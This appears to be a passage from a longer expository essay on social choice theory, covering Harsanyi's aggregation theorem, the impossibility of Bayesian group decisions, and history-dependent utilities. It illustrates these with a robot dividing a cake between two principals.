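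Other departures from expected utility make the toss look worse. In *rank-dependent* theories, a person transforms the probabilities before averaging. If cautious patients square the probability of getting the kidney, a half chance is worth only 0.25 to each, and the toss scores 0.5 in total. A group would then prefer the toss only if its dislike of inequality outweighed the loss.

Bargaining can lead to the same preference without any appeal to fairness. A commenter on the forum post about AI imagines two agents, one that wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and one that wants 90% turned into staples. If they fought, each would have a 30% chance of winning. If an AI must leave neither agent worse off than if they fought, it has to prefer a fair coin toss between paperclips and staples to the certainty of either, which violates independence. Another commenter suggests that the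 agents toss the coin first and then build an AI that maximises the winner's utility. That AI satisfies the axioms, but the agents' joint preference for the toss still violates independence.

Agents who only need a policy can still choose the coin toss, because it lies on a flat side of the Pareto front. Diamond's objection therefore does not affect the theorem about Pareto-optimal policies.

### When a group nearly respects unanimity

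A group might also reject Pareto indifference. Suppose Alice and Bob's group sets W at 0 for throwing the cake away, 30 for either of them getting it all, and 48 for halving it. Halving would be worth 40 in an equally weighted sum, but the group adds 8 because it likes equality. The group then values a 3/4 chance of halving the cake at 36 and the coin toss for the whole cake at 30, although Alice and Bob are each indifferent between them.

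Leandro Nascimento's *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* bounds how far a group's utility W can be from a weighted sum of its members' utilities when the Pareto condition is relaxed by a fixed amount ε. If every member likes *x* at least as much as *y*, the group may still prefer *y*, but W(*y*) can exceed W(*x*) by at most ε. Nascimento proves that when W is an expected utility, it satisfies this condition if and only if it is everywhere within ε/2 of some weighted sum plus a constant, with non-negative weights. If the condition covers only unanimous indifference, the same bound holds, but the weights may be negative. When ε is zero, these are Harsanyi's results.

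For the group that likes equality, the largest violation is 6, the difference between 36 and 30. The closest weighted sum has weights of 1.2 on each person and a constant of −3:

| Outcome | Group's utility | Closest weighted sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets any cake | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Alice gets it all | 30 | 33 | −3 |
| Bob gets it all | 30 | 33 | −3 |
| Each gets half | 48 | 45 | 3 |

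The bound is half of ε because the constant can centre the differences on zero. Without the constant, the differences would run from −6 to 0. Lowering the weighted sum by 3 makes them run from −3 to 3, and no other weighted sum comes closer in this example. Nascimento proves that the smallest possible distance is exactly half the largest violation whenever the utility functions are continuous and the set of lotteries is compact, which includes all cases with finitely many outcomes.

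The bound is informative only if ε is small compared with the range of W. Here W has a range of 48, so an error of 3 is modest. If ε were 48 or more, every possible W would satisfy the bound, even with all the weights set to zero. Multiplying W by 10 would also multiply ε by 10, but rescaling the members' functions would not change ε.

In one of Nascimento's examples, adapted from the economist John Weymark, two members have exactly opposite preferences over three outcomes. They disagree only about the first outcome and are indifferent between the other two, but the group cares only about whether it gets the third. The only approximations are then trivial, with an ε as large as the whole range of W.

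Nascimento's theorem shows that Harsanyi's conclusion doesn't require the group to respect unanimity perfectly. It doesn't address Diamond's objection, because it still assumes that the group ranks lotteries by expected utility.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) allows for distributional concerns by applying unanimity to choices instead of preferences. In its model, group members' choices are partly random. If every member would choose A more often than B, the planner must as well, and must also respect unanimous agreement on certain other statements about choice probabilities. These conditions hold exactly when the planner behaves as if its random utility were a weighted average of the members' random utilities.

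They use this to justify judging a price change by the sum of money that would offset it for the median consumer, so that a few people with very large gains or losses don't dominate the result. Ranking policies by this median violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition. Its advantage is that nobody has to compare how strongly different people feel, but the planner no longer has a group preference that ranks every pair of lotteries.

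### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi presented the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest total welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that the classical utilitarians said little about why we should add welfare up. Jeremy Bentham explained how to do the calculation but didn't argue for using a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding welfare up.

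Sen and Weymark object that the utilities summed in the theorem represent preferences between gambles and may not measure welfare. Suppose the second half of the cake would add as much to Alice's or Bob's welfare as the first, so that none, half and all of it give either of them a welfare of 0, 15 and 30. They also dislike risk, so their choices between gambles give the familiar utilities of 0, 20 and 30. Total welfare is 30 whether the robot halves the cake or gives it all to one of them, so a utilitarian would be indifferent. But the sum of their utilities is 40 if the robot halves the cake and 30 if it doesn't. A group that maximises this sum gives more weight to improving the welfare of whoever has less, which is *prioritarianism*, a rival of utilitarianism.

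Harsanyi replied by accusing Sen of a "camouflage operation". He argued that if we choose policies by adding up these utilities, we are acting as utilitarians, and we gain nothing by refusing to call the numbers welfare. He also held that we observe people's choices between gambles precisely to find out how important different things are to them.

This assumes the point in dispute. Mongin notes that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in 1957 against the fallacy of inferring strength of preference from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Mongin adds that the experimental evidence is mostly against equating the two, and that only an ethical claim could therefore connect them.

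Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "welfare" had a precise enough meaning for the objection to work. If one cube is "twice as big" as another, it may have twice the width, twice the surface area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves argues that the early utilitarians' talk of welfare was similarly imprecise, and probably didn't determine whether Alice's second half of the cake added as much as her first. If so, Harsanyi could choose the scale given by gambles and still be talking about welfare, much as physicists had to choose between two meanings of "mass" after relativity.

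A critic could answer this by describing another scale. Greaves considers counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, measuring whatever in the brain produces happiness, and adding up separate contributions from things like health and housing. Each depends on doubtful assumptions. For example, happiness might not come in countable steps, and the value of good housing may depend on a person's health.

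The dispute bears on whether Harsanyi proved utilitarianism, but it matters less for an agent whose task is to serve its principals' preferences. The agent can maximise a weighted sum of utilities without deciding whether the utilities measure welfare. It still needs the weights. Greaves accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Harsanyi claimed that the theorem doesn't depend on being able to compare people's utilities. Broome finds a hidden comparison in the completeness axiom, since a group that can rank any two lotteries must be able to rank one that is better for Alice against one that is better for Bob. Mongin agrees that the premises contain such a comparison but doubts that it comes from any single premise. Even Pareto indifference contributes, because it makes the group's ranking depend only on the members' utilities. A group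 that has no view on whether Alice or Bob should get the whole cake can't get the weights from the theorem.

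## Whether a group can have one belief and one utility function

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the members of a group agree on all the probabilities. Suppose that Alice and Bob disagree again about the colour of the cake, so that Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, and that they now want a group preference, not just a policy for their robot. The group must rank what the statistician Leonard Savage called *acts*, which give an outcome for each state of the world, as the bet on the cake's colour does. An ordinary Bayesian ranks acts by expected utility, with one probability function for the states and one utility function for the outcomes. If the group must do the same and also respect every preference that Alice and Bob share, it can only copy Alice's preferences or Bob's.

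### Why the group must copy Alice or Bob

If A(red) is again Alice's utility from what happens to a red cake, and so on, Alice and Bob value an act at

0.9 × A(red) + 0.1 × A(green)

0.1 × B(red) + 0.9 × B(green)

A Bayesian group values it at

*p* × W(red) + (1 − *p*) × W(green)

where *p* is the group's probability of red and W is its utility function, which is the same for both colours.

If outcomes can include lotteries, the proof of Harsanyi's theorem also works for acts. If we set the utility of throwing the cake away to 0 for Alice, Bob and the group, Pareto indifference implies that the group's value for any act is *a* times Alice's value plus *b* times Bob's, for some weights *a* and *b*.

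Now take only the acts that throw away a green cake. The terms for green disappear, and for every possible outcome

*p* × W = 0.9*a* × A + 0.1*b* × B

The acts that throw away a red cake give

(1 − *p*) × W = 0.1*a* × A + 0.9*b* × B

The ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 9*a*/*b* in the first equation and *a*/(9*b*) in the second. Both equations describe the same function W, and Alice's utility function isn't a multiple of Bob's, so the ratios have to match. But if neither weight is zero, the first ratio is 81 times the second.

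One of the weights must therefore be zero. If it is Bob's, adding the equations gives W = *a* × A, and the first equation then gives *p* = 0.9. The group has Alice's utility function and Alice's beliefs. (If *a* were negative, the group would rather throw the cake away than halve it, against the wishes of both.)

Even copying Alice's preferences fails if the group must also side with Bob whenever Alice is indifferent. That condition requires both weights to be positive, so no Bayesian group preference is possible.

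The problem arises only because Alice and Bob disagree about both facts and values. If they had the same beliefs, both ratios would be *a*/*b* and Harsanyi's theorem would apply. If they had the same utility function, the ratios wouldn't matter, and the group could use a weighted average of their probabilities. A Pareto-optimal robot uses the same two ratios, one after it sees a red cake and the other after it sees a green one, but a group with a single utility function has to use the same weights for both colours.

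### Three versions of the theorem

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied general procedures for combining opinions. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on their values, that the group adopts any belief all the members share, and that its decisions are always Pareto-optimal. They proved that every such procedure has a dictator, one member whose beliefs the group always adopts. The cake example suggests why. A compromise between 0.9 and 0.1 violates the Pareto condition whenever Alice and Bob want sufficiently different things, and a procedure that sets the group's beliefs without using anyone's values can't make an exception for those cases.

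In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish dropped the assumption of separate procedures. They considered two Bayesians with fixed beliefs and values, as in the proof above, and found that no Bayesian compromise between them respects all their shared preferences.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the result to larger groups in Savage's framework, where all probabilities are subjective. With more than two members, the theorem needs stronger assumptions about how much they differ. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a shorter proof that shows what each assumption contributes:

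- Under Independent Prospects, where each member has a pair of lotteries that matters only to them, everyone with a nonzero weight must have exactly the group's beliefs.
- If no member's probability function is a weighted combination of the others', then everyone with a nonzero weight must have the group's utility function, possibly turned upside down.

If both assumptions hold, only one member can have a nonzero weight.

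Without them, a group can sometimes avoid dictatorship. Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob. She thinks red and green are equally likely, and her utility is 3A − 13B, where A and B are Alice's and Bob's utilities. With weights of 1 for Alice, 1 for Bob and 0.2 for Carol, the terms for a red cake add up to 1.2 × (A − B), and those for a green cake to 0.4 × (A − B). The group can then give red a probability of 0.75 and use A − B as its utility function. This group respects every unanimous preference, although no member shares its beliefs or its values. But this works only because Carol's spite towards Bob has exactly the right strength, and the resulting group wants Bob to go without cake.

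### How the Bayesian mixture escapes

A robot that follows a Bayesian mixture with positive weights respects every preference that Alice and Bob share, and when one of them is indifferent, it follows the other's preference. It also maximises expected utility. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the robot has no single utility function over outcomes. Its utility depends on both whose world is real and what happens to the cake.

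With equal weights, the mixture has four possible states:

| Hidden coin | Cake | Probability | Utility if Alice gets the cake | Utility if Bob gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is real | Red | 0.45 | 30 | 0 |
| Alice is real | Green | 0.05 | 30 | 0 |
| Bob is real | Red | 0.05 | 0 | 30 |
| Bob is real | Green | 0.45 | 0 | 30 |

The robot gives a probability of 0.5 to the cake being red. If it combined that probability with the average of the two utility functions, it would value the bet at 15 and halving the cake at 20. But in the mixture, a red cake is evidence that Alice is real, so the bet is worth 0.45 × 30 + 0.45 × 30 = 27.

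If we leave out the coin, the robot's utility seems to depend on the colour. Giving Alice the cake is worth 27 if the colour is red and 3 if it is green. Theorists call such a utility function *state-dependent*. People can have one too. For example, money may be worth less to someone who is about to die. But neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour.

Mongin proves that a weighted sum always satisfies the Pareto conditions if utilities may depend on the state in any way, but finds this solution unimpressive. Preferences then no longer determine probabilities, because we can multiply a colour's probability by any positive factor and divide its utilities by the same factor without changing the preferences, just as we can with a principal's weight and utilities. Mongin doubts that an agent with such indeterminate beliefs should be called Bayesian.

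One way to determine the agent's probabilities is to ask what it would prefer if it had some other, specified beliefs, assuming that its priorities for each colour would stay the same. The robot cannot satisfy this assumption if it must also respect unanimity in the hypothetical case. If Alice and Bob both thought red and green equally likely, the robot would have to weight their utilities in the same ratio for both colours, but it actually uses 9 to 1 for red and 1 to 9 for green. Mongin finds that with this extra requirement the impossibility result holds again, at least for states where the members' utilities differ enough. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) likewise shows that two Bayesians can rarely compromise even with state-dependent utilities, if those utilities are identifiable.

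The robot can still carry out an agreement between Alice and Bob. It has a consistent plan, and they can calculate what they expect from it. But they can't ask it how likely a red cake is and treat the answer as the group's opinion.

### When the members almost agree

The group might be able to respect everyone if its beliefs were vaguer. An agent can consider a range of probabilities and prefer one act to another only if the first does better under all of them, which leaves some acts unranked. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group that does this can give every member a positive weight only if all the members' ranges overlap. If Alice thought the probability of red was between 0.4 and 0.9, and Bob thought it was between 0.1 and 0.6, the group could use the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

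Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers agents who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each agent has a function *c* that is zero for the most plausible probabilities and higher for less plausible ones. The agent likes act *f* at least as much as act *g* if, for every probability *p*,

(expected utility of *f* under *p*) + *c*(*p*) ≥ (expected utility of *g* under *p*)

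An implausible probability therefore counts against *f* only if *f* does much worse under it. Nakamura proves that if the group respects all unanimous preferences, and each member has a pair of outcomes where the difference matters only to them, then the group's *c* is at least as high as each member's *c* times that member's weight.

Suppose Alice's single most plausible probability of red is 0.51, while Bob's is 0.49. Then at every probability, at least one of them has a positive *c*. If both had positive weights, the group's *c* would be positive everywhere, but by definition it must be zero somewhere. So the group has to rely only on Alice or only on Bob, however similar their views are otherwise.

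A group that almost respects unanimity can do much better, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose Alice and Bob are ordinary Bayesians who assign probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to red, and the group uses 0.5 and adds up their utilities. When both like one act at least as much as another, the group may still prefer the second, but by at most 1.2 on a scale where halving the cake is worth 40. With their original beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, the group rejects, by a margin of 10, the bet that both want.

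### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, blame the Pareto condition itself. In their example, two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, but either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so the duel's expected utility for each is at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, and both prefer to fight.

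The gentlemen agree to the duel only because their disagreements about facts and values cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues use Mongin's term for this, *spurious unanimity*. They argue only that the group shouldn't treat the agreement as a reason for the duel, not that it should forbid the duel.

The bet on the cake has the same structure. If Alice and Bob share a probability *p* of red, the bet gives them a total expected utility of 30*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30, while halving the cake gives them 40. This comparison depends on the scales of their utility functions. But whatever the scales, no shared belief could make both of them want the bet, because each prefers it only if their own chance of winning is above 2/3.

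Whether the robot should refuse to bet depends on whether a group must follow every unanimous preference. Mongin argues that people have authority over their own values but not over the facts, which are open to evidence and criticism. A preference between acts usually depends on both, so a group that follows every unanimous preference must sometimes follow opinions about facts regardless of the evidence behind them. Mongin therefore leans towards requiring the group to follow unanimous preferences only when they are about outcomes, but admits that judgments about outcomes also rest on facts. For example, people think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of what scientists have told them.

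Applying the narrower condition also requires more information. Mongin imagines an insurer that asks a panel of experts which new policy to sell. If the insurer learns only which policies the experts prefer, it can't tell whether they agree for the same reasons. It would have to find out their probabilities and utilities separately.

A robot that Alice and Bob own differs from a government or an insurer. If it halves the cake, they can still bet their halves on the colour, and each will again expect 27. Refusing the bet protects them only if the robot can also stop them from betting with each other. If its authority comes entirely from their consent, it is hard to see why it should override a deal they both understand and want. An insurer who consults experts has no such reason to follow a preference that depends on somebody's mistake.

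### Respecting agreement only when beliefs match

Gilboa and colleagues apply Pareto indifference only to acts for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. These acts include a bet on a fair coin but not a bet on the cake's colour. They prove that a Bayesian group satisfies this restricted form of Pareto indifference if and only if its utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions, up to a constant, and its probability function is a linear combination of their probability functions.

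The first part is Harsanyi's theorem again, since the acts covered by the condition work like lotteries. The second part is more surprising, because it constrains what the group can believe about disputed events. The proof starts with an event to which Alice and Bob both give a probability of 1/2. Both are indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, and must also give the event a probability of 1/2.

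Now suppose that Alice gives events E and F the same probability, and so does Bob, but the group thinks E is more likely. If there are enough events, we can find one whose probability, for Alice, Bob and the group alike, is halfway between the probability of E and the probability that F doesn't happen. Alice and Bob both give this event a probability of 1/2, but the group gives it more than 1/2, which contradicts the first step. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for it. An argument about averages, like the one in Harsanyi's proof, then shows that the dependence is linear.

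The weights on beliefs add up to 1, but they needn't match the weights on utilities. A group could rely mostly on Bob's forecasts and still give Alice's wishes more weight. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's group gives red a probability of 0.5 and halves the cake.

*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) obtains specific weights by looking for one rule that covers all groups. Six axioms lead to a rule that gives equal weight to the beliefs of everyone who isn't indifferent between all acts, and rescales each utility function to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up. One axiom applies when someone who was indifferent between all acts acquires preferences. If the group was indifferent between two acts, it must now adopt that person's preference between them, but only if that person's beliefs and the group's earlier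 beliefs agree on the probabilities of each act's outcomes. Another axiom requires the rule to treat everyone alike, so it can't give more weight to an expert's beliefs.

### Averaging beliefs before or after the evidence

A linear average of beliefs depends on when the group learns something. Dietrich (2021) shows this in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* with a variant of the duel. There are now three possibilities. The first gentleman would win because he is stronger, the second would win because he is stronger, or the second would win because he has a better weapon. The first gentleman's utilities are as before, but the second is so reckless that he values losing at 0, the same as no duel. The group averages their utilities, so a duel is worth 0.5 to the group if the first gentleman wins and −2 if the second does. Everyone then learns that the second gentleman doesn't have a better weapon.

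| | Probabilities before the news | Value of a duel | Probabilities after the news | Value of a duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06, 0 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| Group, linear average | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | −0.19 |
| Group, geometric average | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.01 |

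If the group with the linear average updated its own beliefs by Bayes' rule, its probabilities would go from 0.50 and 0.10 to 0.83 and 0.17, and a duel would be worth about 0.08. If it instead averaged the gentlemen's updated beliefs, a duel would be worth −0.19. A group that averages updated beliefs would therefore plan to fight if this news arrived, but decide against it once the news came.

The two methods differ because the first gentleman thought the news was 90% likely and the second thought it was only 30% likely. Bayes' rule for the group would triple the first gentleman's weight relative to the second's, just as the robot's weights shift in favour of whoever predicted better. A fixed average leaves the weights unchanged. Dietrich notes that letting the weights depend on the members' current preferences wouldn't help, unless one person's beliefs got all the weight. This is because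 current preferences don't show who expected the news.

The alternative is a *geometric* average. For each state, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales the products so they add up to 1. Evidence that rules out some states doesn't change the ratios between a member's probabilities for the remaining states. The ratios between the group's probabilities depend only on the members' ratios and weights, so the group gets the same answer whether it averages first or updates first.

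Dietrich proves that, when the members' values are fixed and there are at least three states, this is the only kind of rule that meets three requirements. The group must update by Bayes' rule, its preferences must change continuously with the members', and it must be indifferent between two acts if all the members are indifferent and agree about every probability. The group's utility function is still a weighted sum. The third requirement, a Pareto condition, is even weaker than Gilboa and colleagues' condition, since a disagreement about any probability can stop it from applying.

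Geometric averages also depend on how finely we describe the states. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's group gives red a probability of 0.5. Suppose we divide green into light and dark green. Alice gives them 0.09 and 0.01, and Bob gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Neither has changed their mind about red, but the group's probability of red rises to about 0.62. A linear average would stay at 0.5. Dietrich replies that people who start to think about finer possibilities often change their own beliefs too, so a linear average wouldn't be stable in practice either.

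### Agreement that comes from ignorance

People can also agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. Suppose a cake is in one of three boxes, and Alice and Bob will share whatever the robot brings them. Alice has seen that the right box is empty, and she gives the left box a probability of 3/4 and the middle one 1/4. Bob has seen that the left box is empty, and he gives the right box 3/4 and the middle one 1/4. If the robot can bring either the middle box or both outer ones, Alice and Bob will both want the outer ones, because each thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the cake is in one of them. But their observations together show that it is in the middle box.

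Pivato and Tchouante (2024) use an example of this kind in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* to argue against Gilboa and colleagues. Mongin and Pivato had named the problem *complementary ignorance* in 2020. Any weighted average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs gives the middle box a probability of 1/4, so the group makes the same mistake as its members. The group has enough information to avoid this mistake, because anyone who knows both people's beliefs can see which box each has ruled out.

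A geometric average with positive weights gets this case right. Each outer box has zero probability according to one member, so the group gives the middle box a probability of 1. However, if Bob had ruled out the left box on a mistaken hunch, that alone would make the group rule it out.

Pivato and Tchouante conclude that one theorem shouldn't determine both the group's utility function, which is an ethical matter, and its beliefs, which depend on evidence. They use a weaker Pareto condition that concerns only utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the cake's weight. If their probabilities are spread smoothly over the possible weights, they will nearly agree that a distant decimal digit of the weight is as likely to be even as odd, and the further along the digit is, the more closely they will agree. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people can agree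 on the odds of a roulette wheel without understanding exactly how it moves.

The condition applies to acts that depend on such digits, and only to what the members prefer in the limit. If they all prefer one act to another in this sense, the group must not have the opposite preference. In the limit the acts work like ordinary lotteries, so by Harsanyi's argument the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with non-negative weights, provided that there are two lotteries that all the members rank the same way. Ordinary evidence doesn't disturb the agreement. If Alice learns that the cake weighs more than a kilogram, a sufficiently distant digit is still about as likely to be even as odd.

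This leaves the group's other beliefs completely open. Even if Alice and Bob are both 90% sure that the cake is red, the group could be 90% sure that it is green. Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate condition for beliefs, which covers acts with the same two possible outcomes, one of which everyone prefers. If the group respects unanimous preferences between such acts, and everyone is an ordinary Bayesian, the group's probability function must be a weighted average of its members'. That average again gives the middle box a probability of 1/4, so a group that wants to pool what its members know needs another way to form its beliefs.

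## Utilities that depend on the whole history

So far, Alice and Bob have cared only about who gets the cake. But how much people value something can also depend on what happened before it. For example, a second week at the same beach may be worth less to Alice than the first. Suppose that she and Bob again agree about all the probabilities, but that their utilities now depend on the whole history.

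"History dependence" can mean three things. A member's utility may depend on the whole sequence of events instead of being a sum of separate rewards, one per step. The group's ranking of possible futures may depend on what has already happened. Or the weights on the members' utilities may depend on past events. One can occur without the others. When Alice and Bob bet on the colour of the cake, their weights shifted with the evidence, although neither cared about the colour. In the next example, the weights stay fixed, but the best choice still depends on the past.

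### What the agent has to remember

Suppose Alice and Bob share a telescope and have time for two turns. A fair coin decides who gets the first turn, and the robot decides who gets the second. Each of them gets a utility of 1 from looking at least once, and a second look adds nothing. This utility can't be a sum of separate rewards for the two turns, because each turn would have to be worth 1 on its own, and both together would then be worth 2.

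If the robot gives the second turn to whoever missed the first, Alice and Bob each get 1, for a total of 2. Now suppose the robot ignores the first turn and gives the second to Alice with a fixed probability *p*. If Alice had the first turn, the average total is 2 − *p*, because Bob misses out with probability *p*. If Bob had the first turn, the average is 1 + *p*. The expected total is therefore

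½ × (2 − *p*) + ½ × (1 + *p*) = 1.5

whatever the value of *p*, so randomising can't make up for the lack of memory.

Every Pareto-optimal policy still maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities. The proof uses only the policies' expected utilities and the agent's ability to mix policies, so it doesn't matter whether a utility is a sum of rewards. But the agent has to remember whatever the utilities depend on. One way is to include this record in the state, so that "Alice has had a turn" and "Bob has had a turn" are different states. The agent can then plan backwards from the last step as usual.

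The record can be much shorter than the history. Ten turns can go to Alice and Bob in 1,024 different orders, but the robot only needs to know whether Alice, Bob or both have had a turn. If Alice cared about the exact order, the robot would have to remember the whole sequence, and the number of possible records would double with every turn.

An agent with several principals may also have to remember things that it could forget if it had only one. Suppose a lesson on Monday makes a turn on Tuesday worth 3 to Alice instead of 1, while the turn is worth 2 to Bob either way. Alice wants the turn whether or not she had the lesson, so a robot that served only her could forget the lesson. A robot that weights their utilities equally has to remember it, because the turn should go to Alice if she had the lesson and to Bob if she didn't.

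### When a group can ignore the past

It would be convenient if a group could rank possible futures without looking up the past. Stéphane Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) gives strict limits on when this is possible. The theorem has three premises:

- *The Pareto condition*: the group follows any preference between whole histories that its members share.
- *History independence*: the group's ranking of futures from any date onwards is the same whatever happened before that date.
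- *Time consistency*, or dynamic consistency: if two plans begin in the same way, the group ranks them today as it will rank what remains of them later.

If all three hold, the members' utilities must be additive over time, and the group must rank histories by a linear combination of those utilities.

The telescope example shows how the premises can conflict. If Alice has had the first turn, she is indifferent about who gets the second, and Bob wants it. A Pareto condition that sides with Bob when Alice is indifferent ranks "Alice, then Bob" above "Alice, then Alice". It likewise ranks "Bob, then Alice" above "Bob, then Bob". Time consistency then requires the group, after the first turn, to want the second to go to the other person, but history independence requires the group to have the same preference whoever went first.

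Alice's lesson causes a similar conflict, although she wants the turn on Tuesday with or without it. Suppose the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of expected utilities, with positive weights. If its ranking of what happens on Tuesday can't depend on Monday, it must trade Alice's chance of a turn against Bob's at the same rate whether or not she had the lesson. The lesson doesn't change what the turn is worth to Bob, so the rate stays the same only if the lesson doesn't change what the turn is worth to Alice either. If this holds for every pair of futures, Alice's past never affects how much better one future is for her than another. Her utility is then one number for the past plus another for the future.

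If utilities are additive, a group that maximises a weighted sum can ignore the past, because past rewards add the same amount to the score of every possible future. Under most other formulas, the group has to take the past into account. Suppose Alice and Bob divide one cake on Monday and another on Tuesday, each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20, and the group maximises the lower of their two totals. If Alice got all of Monday's cake, halving Tuesday's gives totals of 50 and 20, while giving it all to Bob gives 30 and 30. The group therefore gives Tuesday's cake to whichever of them didn't get Monday's.

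*The aggregation of preferences* concludes that people's preferences are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. The members don't need to discount the future equally, unless the group's ranking must also be the same at every date, a requirement studied by Zuber (2011), in *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?*

When the members' utilities aren't additive, the premises can't all hold. A robot following a plan that was Pareto-optimal from the start keeps the Pareto condition and time consistency, so its ranking of futures has to depend on the past. In the telescope example, this only requires recording who had the first turn.

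### Weights that make up for the past

A group that cares about equality may have to change its weights as well. Hayashi (2016), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, studies groups that satisfy time consistency, a Pareto condition and several other axioms, one of which is that adding the same amount to everyone's total utility never changes the ranking. If the members discount the future equally, the group must either use a weighted sum with constant weights or maximise

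−[*a*¹ × exp(−λ × Alice's total) + *a*² × exp(−λ × Bob's total)]

with one such term for each member. The *a*'s are weights, and λ is a positive number that is larger the more the group dislikes inequality. Each total consists of past and future utility, so

exp(−λ × total) = exp(−λ × past) × exp(−λ × future)

The group can therefore multiply each weight by exp(−λ × past) and apply the same formula to the future alone. This shifts weight from people who have done well so far to people who have done badly.

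For example, suppose λ is 0.1, there is no discounting and the weights start out equal. The group halves Monday's cake if it can. But if Alice somehow gets all of it, her weight falls to about 0.05 and Bob's rises to 0.95. Halving Tuesday's cake would then score −0.14 and giving it all to Bob would score −0.09, so the group gives it all to Bob.

Under Critch and Russell's rule, by contrast, whoever loses a bet also loses weight, because the rule rewards accurate predictions. Hayashi's exponential rule instead compensates for low utility. Hayashi also considers groups whose members disagree about probabilities. If such a group has no concern for equality, its weights follow Critch and Russell's rule.

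### Ignoring what might have happened

A group may also have to decide whether to ignore things that could have happened but didn't. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, approaches this through decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events. Hammond starts with three conditions on an agent's behaviour:

- The agent has an acceptable choice at every decision point in every finite tree.
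- Its choice at a given point is the same whether we consider the whole tree or only the part that remains.
- The results of its choices depend only on which lotteries over consequences are available, and not on the shape of the tree. Hammond calls this *consequentialism*.

Together, these imply that the agent ranks lotteries in accordance with the independence axiom. With a continuity condition, the agent also maximises expected utility.

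Hammond then adds two conditions for groups. First, the group considers only each person's own chances, not how they correlate with other people's. Second, if a decision affects only one person, the group does what is best for that person. Suppose Alice and Bob are both indifferent between lotteries L and M. We can turn L into M by first replacing Alice's prospects and then Bob's. Each step affects only one person, who is indifferent, so the group is indifferent too. This gives Pareto indifference, and the weighted sum follows by Harsanyi's theorem.

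Hammond's agent can still take the past into account, because a consequence includes everything ethically relevant that happened on the way to it. For example, the consequence can include the fact that Bob has already used the telescope. So Hammond, unlike Zuber, doesn't require utilities to be additive over time. But the agent must ignore the branches of the tree that it didn't reach, unless they too form part of the consequence.

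*Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects* (Mongin and Pivato, 2015) derives the weighted sum without using decision trees or assuming expected utility. We can picture each option as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each state of the world, where each cell contains that person's utility in that state. If two options differ in only one row, the group must follow that person's preference, which is a form of the Pareto condition. If they differ in only one column, the group must follow its ranking for that state, which can't depend on the other columns. Given continuity and some assumptions about which grids are possible, the group must rank options by adding up one value per cell.

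If the group's ranking is also the same for every state, then the group and its members must all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and the group's utility is a weighted sum. Mongin and Pivato call the finding ambivalent because it gives Harsanyi's argument weaker premises but also means that the argument can't work for people who reject expected utility. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, independently reached a similar result for a broad class of preferences, including those of people who dislike unknown probabilities. Zuber notes that a group could avoid this result if its ranking depended on what might have happened in other states, as some advocates of fair chances propose, but it would then have to deal with time consistency.

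### A mother who won't toss twice

The economist Mark Machina illustrated this difficulty with a story in 1989, which Hayashi quotes. A mother has one treat to give to either her daughter Abigail or her son Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either outright. Benjamin has her put this preference in writing. He loses the toss, shows her the note and demands another, since she has said she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She replies, "You had your chance!"

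If only the remaining possibilities matter, Benjamin has a point, because his mother faces the same choice as before the toss. But agreeing to one more toss whenever he loses the first would give him a 3/4 chance of the treat, which isn't what she wanted. If she agreed every time he lost, he would be certain to get it eventually, and if Abigail had the same right, the tossing would never end. The mother can carry out her plan only if she takes the earlier toss into account.

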